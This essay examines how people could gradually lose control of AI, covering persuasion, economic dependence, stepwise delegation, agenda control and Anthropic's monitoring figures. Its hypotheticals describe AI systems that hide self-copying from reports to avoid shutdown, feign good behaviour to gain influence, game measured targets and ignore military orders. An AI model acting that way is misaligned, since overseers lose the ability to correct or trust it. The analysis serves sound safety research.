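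Even a perfect balance of persuasive power between AI systems would not always help humans keep control. If equally persuasive systems argue for and against a shutdown, their effects may cancel out on average and leave the public evenly split. Where a shutdown requires broad agreement, that split would help a system trying to avoid one.

### Opinion is not obedience

A person can agree with an AI system and still not do what it asks. Hackenburg and colleagues tested action as well as opinion in one experiment. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children, and participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers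 had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller step than disobeying an employer or letting a dangerous system run. No experiment here asked people to break a rule, risk their job or act against their own interests. The maintainer's refusal suggests that people can keep to a professional duty under quite determined pressure. This is the most serious objection to Hinton's argument as it applies to the few decision-makers he has in mind.

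A long relationship might weaken the objection. People do things for friends and trusted advisers that they wouldn't do for strangers, and an AI assistant that had given an official good advice for five years might earn the same trust. But human advisers earn trust too, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI systems' advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows. An official's deputy may therefore have more influence than the official's AI assistant, particularly if the deputy says the assistant has gone wrong.

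Control of information weakens the objection more. An AI system does not have to overcome an official's sense of duty if it can convince him that his duty does not require him to act. Suppose a safety officer has firm orders to shut a system down if it starts copying itself, but he relies on the system's own reports to know what it is doing. If the system leaves the copying out of its reports, he will obey his orders and the system will keep running. If it also chose which options he saw, it would need to persuade him even less.

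People seem to be bad at noticing false information from AI. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relationship to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt that they had learned just as much when the claims were inaccurate. In the 2025 experiments, when GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, the share of its claims that fact-checking rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The safety officer could protect himself with an independent source, such as a log that the system cannot edit, but only if he still had one and someone on his staff could read it.

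Lying would be risky for an AI system, because people who discovered one lie might distrust everything else it had told them. A true argument would be safer. If hospitals and employers can't manage without the system, it can truthfully warn that a shutdown will close hospitals and stop wages. An operator who then refuses to shut it down may not be weak or deceived.

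## Economic dependence on AI

A hospital can come to depend on AI without anyone tricking it. Its managers can buy whatever works best, year after year, until shutting down the AI really would close the operating theatres. Competition speeds this up, because managers who would rather adopt AI slowly have to keep up with rivals who adopt it quickly.

### Two firms that check their AI's work

Imagine two accounting firms that use AI to prepare tax returns and pay people to verify them. A firm that dropped verification would save money and could cut its prices, but some mistakes would get through. The table shows each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars, with firm A's first.

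| | B keeps verification | B drops verification |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps verification | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| A drops verification | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

If firm B keeps verification, firm A earns 12 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops it, A earns 6 by dropping it and 4 by keeping it. The same is true for B, so each firm earns more by dropping verification, whatever the other does. Both drop it and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it. Neither gains customers, because both have cut their prices, and both pay for the mistakes. Nobody at either firm now knows what is in the tax returns, even though the AI systems have done nothing except prepare them.

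This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is easier to escape when the same firms face it every year. Suppose each firm verifies until the other stops, and then stops for good. Let *δ* be the value a firm places today on a dollar of profit next year. A firm that always verifies earns 10 a year, which is worth 10 ÷ (1 − *δ*) today. A firm that stops first earns 12 that year and 6 every year after, which is worth 12 + 6*δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*). Verifying is at least as good whenever *δ* is one third or more, and almost any healthy firm values next year's profit above that.

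Two patient firms could both keep their human checkers if each could see whether the other still had any. This would be harder with forty firms, especially if one were close to bankruptcy. A regulator could also fine firms that stopped verifying. In the two-firm case, any fine above $2 million would make verifying the better choice whatever the other firm did. But the regulator would have to catch the firms that stopped, and it could not fine a competitor abroad.

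The example also assumes that the firms pay for their own mistakes. If their clients bore most of the cost, the firms might earn 11 each after both dropped verification, and neither would want to bring it back.

### The rising price of stopping

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes what could happen as such choices accumulate, a process it calls erosion of control. Hendrycks, who also made the argument about natural selection, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI.

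In this account, AI systems start by writing emails and doing administrative work. Later they run projects, then departments, then supply chains too large for people to manage. Once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI to keep up. Eventually nobody can remove it from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. Governments cannot remove it from their armed forces either, because an army without AI would lose to one with it. Each step saves time or money, so each looks sensible to whoever takes it.

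As an economy comes to depend on an AI system, the cost of shutting it down can rise until a shutdown that was once worthwhile no longer is. Suppose a government thinks the system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would destroy half of one year's economic output. The expected loss is 5% of a year's output, so a shutdown that costs 2% is worthwhile, but one that costs more than 5% is not.

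Five years later, the danger is the same, but many more businesses rely on the system, and switching it off would cost 20% of output. A shutdown would now mean giving up 20% to avoid an expected loss of 5%. It would be worth it only if the government put the chance of disaster at 40% or more. If the cost grew at a steady rate, it passed 5% after about two years, so the government had only those two years to act, probably with less evidence of danger than it had later.

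The comparison changes if the harm recurs. Losing 20% of output once is better than losing 5% every year if the government looks more than four years ahead, but a government facing an election soon may not look that far.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a future AI infrastructure to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense cost. The comparison supports their point about cost but not their point about control, because engineers can control a grid without shutting it all off. They can disconnect one district or replace one transformer. A country that could replace one AI supplier at a time would have similar control, however much it depended on AI as a whole. It would lose that control if all the suppliers had the same fault or if nobody could tell which one was failing.

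The paper's main proposal is a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that might bring dominance. This would do little about the erosion of human control through economic dependence, because there is no single project to sabotage.

### The six claims of *Gradual Disempowerment*

The fullest version of the argument from dependence comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas wrote it with Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. They make six claims:

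1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways: explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
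4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so when one goes wrong it can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The argument rests mostly on implicit influence, which Kulveit and colleagues think is hard to notice because nobody has ever lived without it. Even rulers who care nothing for their people have a reason to feed them, because a government that let its workers starve would soon have no tax revenue and no army, whether or not it held elections.

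The two kinds of influence overlap, because explicit influence often depends on people's work being needed. The paper counts a strike as explicit influence, but a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Consumers can boycott a company only if they have money to withhold, and most of them get it by working. A vote depends less directly on work, but it has an effect only if officials accept the result.

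| System | Explicit influence | Implicit influence | What AI could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Purchases, boycotts, strikes | Firms need workers, and workers' wages pay for most of what firms sell | Labour, and decisions about spending |
| Culture | Education, criticism, moderation of content | Ideas need people to spread them | Writers, artists, companions and part of the audience |
| States | Elections, consultations, protest | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Tax revenue from work, administration, policing |

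The blogger thezvi mostly agrees with the argument, but says in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the six claims leave out people's ability to rebel physically. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolution later in their paper, as a last resort that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could take away.

### How people could lose economic influence

Consumers account for roughly 70% of spending in the US economy, and Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Workers therefore produce most of the economy's output and, as consumers, choose most of what it makes. If AI systems did the work, wages would shrink, and people would lose power as consumers unless governments redistributed a great deal of income.

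Earlier machines did not have this effect because they automated narrow tasks and left more complicated work to people. The paper argues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, that AI might take over that work too. A person using a calculator still has to decide which sum to do, but an AI system can increasingly make that decision as well as do the arithmetic.

Firms would have reasons to replace workers with AI besides the quality of its work. They can copy an AI system much faster than they can train a person. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but face few equivalent taxes or rules for AI. A student who thinks AI will soon translate contracts won't spend five years learning to do it, and the resulting shortage of translators will push law firms towards AI even if it isn't quite good enough.

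Wages could rise for much of this period. In a simple model that the paper adapts from work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, automation at first makes the remaining human work more valuable. Wages collapse only once too few tasks are left for people, which happens before AI can perform every task. Workers might therefore see little reason to object until shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

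Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and consumers spend 70 of them. If the economy grows tenfold while consumers' spending doubles, consumers spend 140 units out of 1,000. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 70% to 14%, and most of the economy serves some other purpose, perhaps building data centres to run more AI. This is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford food.

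The step from 70% to 14% needs an explanation, because somebody has to own the other 860 units. If people own them, then people, though perhaps very few, still decide what the economy is for. The paper suggests that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, or might make so many spending decisions that their owners no longer matter.

### Culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" for beliefs, customs, art and media, and treat these as things that compete to spread. Until now they have needed people to spread them, which limits how harmful a successful idea can be. A sect that persuades its members to stop eating, for example, will not last long. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another, an idea could spread even while it ruined the people who believed it.

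An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users published their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from Meta. The paper describes Sydney as having done little harm. Sydney also relied heavily on people, who found it fascinating and shared it, so it is weak evidence that ideas can thrive without human hosts.

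The paper's argument about states has more historical precedent. Governments have expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. A government funded by oil revenue instead of taxes has less need to listen to its citizens. Political scientists call these rentier states, and the paper compares them to future states funded by taxes on AI companies. AI could also replace the police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

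Norway remained a democracy after it found oil in 1969, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue. But Norway still needs its teachers, soldiers and engineers, so it doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if the state no longer needed people's work. Retired people may be a better test. Few of them work, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. This comparison is also limited, because the state still needs everyone else, and they have a reason to want retired people treated well, since they expect to retire one day.

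Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the economy, culture or the state to correct one another can move the problem instead of solving it. If AI companies became too powerful, for instance, voters could have the government tax them and share out the money. But citizens who once paid for the government would then live on its payments, and the government could threaten to stop them. Protecting culture by giving officials power over what people read would have a similar drawback.

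The companies could also act before a tax is passed. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence legislation and public attitudes to smoking. An AI company could lobby against a tax while its chatbots made people fonder of AI, and each success would help pay for the next. Governments in most rich countries eventually taxed and restricted tobacco anyway, with help from doctors and voters whom the industry did not control. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this kind of outside help.

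### How dependent the economy is now

Many firms use AI, but few seem close to needing it to operate. In the US Census Bureau's business surveys, only a minority of firms use AI, though the share is growing. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, fewer than half of respondents said AI had affected their company's operating profit at all.

Adoption figures are a poor measure of dependence, because a firm that uses AI only to edit emails counts the same as one that could not operate without it. A better measure would be how much output a country would lose if all its AI stopped. If a fifth of firms used AI and each lost a tenth of its output, the country would lose about 2%, assuming the firms were of average size. Both numbers are rough guesses, and a tenth may well be too high for most firms. On those guesses, the United States would be near the beginning of the shutdown example, when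 the losses from stopping were still bearable.

Labour's share of income is also far above the near-zero level that the argument leads to, but it has been less stable than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. A narrower measure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers businesses outside farming, had fallen to about 54% by 2025, its lowest since 1947. Most of the decline came before firms had chatbots, so AI cannot be the main cause.

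The clearest sign of change is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, while overall employment kept growing. Other factors, such as a general slowdown in hiring, may have contributed. But firms that don't hire beginners now will have fewer experienced people in ten years, which would make it harder to go back to relying on human workers.

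These figures fall short of showing that people are losing control of the economy, but they are not strong evidence against the argument either. In the paper's model, wages hold up until late in the process, so we would expect healthy labour statistics early on whether or not the argument is right.

### Whether ownership would protect people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique written as rough notes, accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that they would become economically powerless. AI systems don't own property by default. If they earn nothing, all income goes to the humans who own capital, and they can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

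Kulveit replied online that owners may find it hard to keep their share while technology transforms the economy. The paper cites an essay by Beren Millidge about the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Kulveit added that property and taxation both depend on the state, so people who lived on them would need the state's continued support. Wages depend on the state too, as the critique's author pointed out. But a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while someone who lives entirely on investments has no other income if they lose them.

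People may also come to own AI systems without controlling them. thezvi thinks the argument needs a seventh claim: people will increasingly let AI systems run without their owners' direct control, because systems that wait for instructions lose to those that don't. He is responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who he thinks wrongly assumes that whoever owns an AI system controls it. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical company board that overrules its AI system's strategy and then sees the share price collapse. The directors keep all their legal powers, but they will be reluctant to overrule the system again.

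A board that follows an AI's strategy without understanding it may still be getting what it wants. Shareholders today rarely understand the companies they own but still profit from them. The board would lose something important only if the strategy stopped serving its interests and the board either could not tell or could not afford to change the strategy.

The ownership argument is much stronger for some people than for others, because most people own little beyond a home and a pension, if that. The critique accepts that AI could concentrate wealth and power in very few hands, and disputes only that *everyone* would be disempowered. A world run by a few hundred owners would not be a loss of control as the safety report defines it, but everyone else would still have little power.

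### Whether votes and human work would protect people

Governments could respond to their voters, and the critique argues that few governments would have to cooperate, because only a handful of countries and companies lead in AI. The leaders of those countries and companies have strong reasons to keep their own power. They also deal with one another repeatedly, so they could punish anyone who broke an agreement.

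Kulveit doubts that leaders have as much power as this assumes. Prime ministers and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them, and they can keep formal authority after losing real authority. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. Another participant in the discussion objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered it. If the comparison holds, leaders would notice that they were losing power and fight to keep it, so the process might be less gradual than the paper's title suggests.

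People might also keep some influence through their work. Economists point out that even if AI were better at everything, people could still earn a living in the jobs where AI's advantage was smallest, as long as there was not enough AI to do all the work. But nobody would pay a bookkeeper $30 an hour for work that an AI system did equally well for $3. As AI became cheaper and more plentiful, wages in such jobs could fall below the cost of living.

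Other jobs would hold their value because customers want a person to do them. Couples may always prefer a human singer at their wedding, and many patients will want a human midwife. It may also be a long time before robots can do plumbing. Such work could provide a decent income but not necessarily influence. Wedding singers, for example, could not bring down a government by going on strike, as power station engineers can. The implicit influence in the paper's second claim would survive only if people kept doing work that the economy or the state could not manage without.

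### Whether obedient AI would warn people

The critique mainly objects that the argument becomes much weaker if AI systems reliably do what their users want. Leaders could ask a truthful assistant where their decisions were taking them, and it would tell them they were about to lose power. AI could then help them negotiate a way out. The critique's guess is that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

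But a warning doesn't change anyone's incentives. In the accounting example, an honest assistant would tell firm A's manager that both firms were heading for profits of 6 instead of 10. It would also advise her to drop verification anyway, because her firm would earn less if it were the only one to keep it. The assistant helps only if it can arrange an agreement that both firms trust. AI might be good at that, since it could negotiate quickly and perhaps verify what each side was doing.

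It also matters whom the AI obeys. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, in which case they may not be instructed to protect the people who nominally run it. If they obeyed the president personally, the president could become a dictator. Some people would also ignore a warning. One defender of the paper imagined a leader who accepts being rich and powerful for a hundred years in return for letting AI have everything afterwards. Anyone who refused would have to compete in the meantime with those who accepted.

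The dispute is largely about how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to keep people in charge, which one critic illustrated with rough numbers. In the example, two companies are racing to build very powerful AI, and the winner takes everything. Company B cares whether people stay in charge, and company A doesn't. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, so it would win half the time if keeping people in charge didn't delay it.

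If researchers already know how to make AI obey, B's AI can compete just as hard as A's while still leaving the final say to people, and its chance stays close to one half. If they don't, B might spend a month on the problem. It then wins only if it began more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. If the month's work succeeds half the time, the chance that B wins with people still in charge is

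2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

The critic regards this as a one-time setback for B. The paper's defenders expect it to recur, because each new generation of AI will offer another chance to gain speed by taking less care. A second month of delay would cut the first factor from 2/6 to 1/6, and a third would cut it to zero. In a real industry the winner would probably not take everything, so delay would hurt B less. But if care always slowed companies down, careful ones would keep losing ground until someone imposed the same delay on the careless ones.

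The critique also suggests that people could wait and respond to gradual disempowerment as it happens, when they would understand it better and have more capable AI to help. This is reasonable if the economic loss from stopping stays small. In the shutdown example, though, the loss grew from 2% of output to 20% while the government waited five years to learn more. Waiting would be much safer if firms and ministries had to show each year that they could still operate for a week without their AI systems.

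## Decisions handed to AI step by step

A firm could pass a test of running for a week without AI and still have lost control of what it does, if its managers can no longer tell when they should do without it.

Suppose a city lets an AI system order supplies for one department. The system places ten orders a day of up to $200 each, and an official checks them every evening, so it can spend at most $2,000 before anyone looks. It makes fewer mistakes than the clerks did, so each year the official doubles the limit per order, the number of departments it serves and the number of days between checks. After three years the system can place 640 orders of up to $1,600 each between checks, worth about $1 million in total. That is 512 times the original sum, although the official only doubled each of the three figures once a year.

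The system has gained autonomy because its permissions and scope have widened and it runs for longer between reviews. The official still has all her original formal powers. But if she spends an eight-hour day on each check, she has 45 seconds per order, and she will mostly approve what she sees.

The city does not depend on the system economically. It could hire its clerks back for a few hundred thousand dollars a year, and no school would close in the meantime. But its official needs to understand what she is approving. A hospital that could not last a day without AI to run its ventilators needs a backup, even though its doctors may still decide every treatment. Competition can speed up the handover of decisions, but a purchasing office has no competitors and may still hand them over step by step, because each step saves work.

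### Who can settle a decision

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, describes such changes mathematically. It is based on social choice theory, which studies how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members, when they agree, can settle a choice whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would end this power. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

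In the model, people can lose their say in three ways:

- Human disenfranchisement: fewer people take part in decisions, because AI has automated their part away.
- AI enfranchisement: AI systems join the group that decides, formally or in effect.
- AI agenda control: AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

If the committee replaced its members with AI systems one at a time, the ten trios would change as follows.

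| Committee | Trios of people only | Mixed trios | Trios of AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people, 1 AI system | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |

After two replacements, the three remaining people can still get their way if they all agree. After the third, the AI systems have a majority and can decide everything without the people, who now need an AI system's vote to decide anything. The third replacement would probably look no more dramatic than the first two. An AI system can also have a vote in effect without holding a formal seat, if a member always votes as her AI assistant recommends.

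Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In the example the minimal size is always three, so only the membership reveals the change. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This is also true of a human dictatorship or a jury that has to be unanimous, so it is a sign of trouble only if we also know who is in the coalition. The sign may also come too late, since the committee in the last row still has ten minimal coalitions even though its two people can no longer stop anything.

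It is easiest to tell whose agreement a decision needed when a committee has a written voting rule. In a ministry, nobody records this. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Boudreaux suggests watching simpler trends: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles. A fall in overrides is hard to interpret, because people overrule a system less often both when it improves and when they stop paying attention.

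*AI as Strategist* (2026), an analysis of experiments in which AI agents devised strategy, predicts that agents will trade dozens of moves a day while human decision-makers look on helplessly. A general who needed half an hour to think about each move could consider only 16 in an eight-hour day, and would have to approve the rest without thinking them through.

### Three options out of ten

Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people do not know about the options they never see. For example, a committee choosing among ten possible sites for a new school might vote freely, but only on the three sites that an AI system shortlisted.

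Suppose the members would all rank the ten sites in the same order if they saw them. The system can make any site win except their two least favourite, by listing it with two sites they like less. It can therefore choose among eight of the ten sites, although the minutes record a unanimous human decision.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in the coalitions that decide high-stakes matters. Such a requirement would not detect the problem here. All five voters are people, so the committee would meet any minimum, but no three of them could choose any of the seven missing sites.

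The system may have dropped the best site without any scheming, because an old planning rule favours places near a bus stop and the stop there closed last month. Human secretaries make mistakes like this too, but committee members can question a secretary, and somebody in another department may remember the missing site. The members have no second source if the same AI system writes the shortlist, prepares the briefing on each site and answers their questions. Letting any member look through all ten sites and put one back on the shortlist would help, as long as the members had time.

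### When the measured results look good

The city's official gave the purchasing system more power because its results were good, but her reasoning is only as sound as her way of measuring results. Paul Christiano built an account of lost control on this weakness in *What failure looks like* (2019). He described what he expected to happen if researchers failed to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. He thought that catastrophe would probably not come from one AI system that quickly gained a decisive advantage.

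He begins by observing that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can easily count complaints, but the crimes it prevented are much harder to count. Suppose it tells an AI system to reduce complaints. The system tests a thousand versions of the complaints form and keeps the one that cuts complaints most, which has twelve extra questions. Complaints fall by 30%, but burglaries continue as before. The police force has always had some temptation to discourage complaints, but without AI it could never have tested a thousand forms.

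At first, people would notice such failures and improve the measures or forbid the worst tricks. Christiano expects this work to eventually become too complicated for them. They would then give it to AI systems too, and judge those systems by some other measure. Investors would still own companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing that their money was doing good. People really would get richer for a while, so they might never agree on when things had gone wrong.

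AI could also help people notice when a measure is misleading, for example by interviewing a random sample of residents about burglaries. That would make the slow decline much less likely, provided that the AI was not rewarded for giving reassuring answers.

The second half of Christiano's account concerns systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wants influence has a reason to perform well, because doing so gets it more important work. Its developers would therefore struggle to tell it apart from a system that simply does its job. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but thought it very plausible that it would do so by default. He was also somewhat optimistic because developers change systems gradually, so they might arrive at well-behaved ones before any system was clever enough to gain influence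 by pretending to be well-behaved.

In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems would be useful and harmless as long as that served them. Then a war or a serious cyberattack might cause many automated systems to fail together, when people could no longer manage without them. He also imagines a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and their automated forces ignore it.

One reader objected that this account obscures its ending, in which AI systems command armed forces that even a united humanity could not defeat. If that is right, AI systems would end up with a collective advantage that people had given them through a series of promotions.

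### What happens to the people who check

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that people could lose control by no longer learning how to run their civilisation, even without misleading measures or systems that seek influence. He estimates that about 100 billion people have lived and that they have spent roughly a trillion years in total teaching and learning, or about ten years each. Every generation had to do this because only people could keep civilisation going. If machines could run it, the practical reason to learn would disappear. Few students would spend ten years learning to manage a power grid that machines already managed, and after one generation had skipped the training, nobody would be left to teach the next.

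Few people would study sewage treatment for pleasure, the way millions still play chess even though computers have beaten the best players for decades. Machines could store the knowledge and teach it to anyone who asked, but if the only teacher were the system that ran the grid, its students could not use what they learned to check whether it ran the grid well. Russell's remedy is mainly cultural, since people would have to value competence and independence for their own sake.

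Researchers have measured smaller versions of this problem among professionals. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite good evidence against it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of these suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
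|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group missed more than half of the planted errors. Other studies have found smaller effects. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, mostly of studies in medicine, found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

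The same figures could persuade a hospital to stop checking. Suppose an AI system graded 96% of mammograms correctly, and a very experienced radiologist reviewed its work with the success rates in the table. The final grade would be correct in

0.96 × 82% + 0.04 × 46% ≈ 81%

of cases, because she would overrule the system more often when it was right than when it was wrong. A hospital that compared 81% with 96% would have a good reason to drop the review. It would then have nobody to notice the other 4%. In practice, she would probably trust such an accurate system more. She would then overrule fewer correct grades, but she would also catch fewer of the mistakes.

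Skills may also fade with disuse. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to highlight growths which might become cancerous. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before the system was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. This was not a randomised trial, so a heavier workload or different patients could explain some of the fall. The study also did not test whether the doctors' skill returned when they stopped using AI, which matters more for whether people could take back decisions they had handed to AI.

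### How much of its research Anthropic delegates

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, proposes ways to track how much AI development is done by AI. The company reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the research group Epoch AI devised the scale behind this figure. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). "Leads" refers to AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of Anthropic's work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

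Anthropic's own models made the ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal documents and messages in July. Claude investigated how staff did them, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. If Claude exaggerates its own contribution, 26% is too high. But a constant exaggeration could not explain the rise from under 1% if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

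"Leads" is a stronger word than the definition supports, because a person still writes the prompt and supervises. The figure measures how much of the work Claude carries out, and it gives little information about who decides what Anthropic should research.

Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. People also see other cases, because staff supervise the agents they use. Still, no human team could read a billion decisions a month, so Anthropic has to rely on AI to choose which ones deserve a person's attention. This gives AI a form of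 agenda control, although Anthropic designed the process to catch misbehaviour.

Human review also slows the work down. By June, human code review had become the bottleneck in Anthropic's output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Any company in this position will be tempted to cut back on review.

There is weaker evidence that AI could take over decisions about what to try next in research. Tom's Hardware describes a study in which, 64% of the time, Anthropic's models proposed a better next step than a human researcher had taken. But Anthropic picked the 129 moments it tested because the human's choice left room for improvement, so the models would probably do worse on a random sample.

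An outside assessment suggests that people were still making the most important contributions to AI development at Anthropic in late 2026. METR reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Outsiders cannot properly check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

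Not all of Anthropic's customers delegate more each year. In 2025, three-quarters of the companies working with Claude used it for "full task delegation", such as writing a whole report (Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025)). But in a later usage report, Anthropic found that the share of chat app conversations in which people learned something, revised work or asked for feedback had grown to just over half. Use by other companies' software remained mostly automated.

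### Experts and autopilots

People have always let others decide for them, and they can usually change their minds. A patient lets a surgeon decide where to cut, and a pilot lets an autopilot hold the course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people. They may keep the effective right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

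Aviation has kept all of these. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot with one button. Airlines employ people who can fly without it and make them practise in simulators. In 2013 the US aviation regulator, worried about pilots' manual skills, encouraged airlines to have them fly by hand more often. Every flight also ends within a day, so a mistaken decision to trust the autopilot cannot go unnoticed for years.

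Even so, taking over from an automated system is sometimes difficult. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew misunderstood the situation and stalled the aircraft, which hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Casner and colleagues (2014) later tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation switched off. Their ability to handle the aircraft was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. This is worrying for managers and officials, whose work consists almost entirely of judgement.

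The comparison with autopilots holds for narrow tasks with quick, visible results, such as ordering stationery or planning delivery routes. Passengers would notice if an autopilot flew them to the wrong city. But if an AI system spent eight years steering a country's schools towards whatever the exams measure, the problem could go unnoticed because exam results would rise and parents might be pleased. Unlike an autopilot, an AI system might also choose the goal itself or decide which options people hear about.

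Human experts are a closer match, because they do choose which options other people hear about. A surgeon may mention only two of five treatments, but her patient can ask another surgeon, who trained elsewhere and may mention a third. A second opinion is worth much less if it comes from the same AI model as the first. Experts also retire, so each profession has to keep training people who can do the work and criticise those who do it badly. If an AI system that never retires does the work instead, the profession no longer needs to train these people.

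Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise. The city in the example might only need an official to order one department's supplies by hand for a month each year. Keeping enough people able to run a tax system or a power grid would cost far more, and those people would have to be willing to spend years learning work that a machine already did better.

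## Noticing a loss of control and reversing it

Losing some skills, and even some authority, could be tolerable if people noticed in time to get them back. They would have little chance to do so with the leading system Bostrom describes, because it would disable its rivals within months. If no system seizes power all at once, people should have time to see what is going wrong and correct it.

### The case that people will have time

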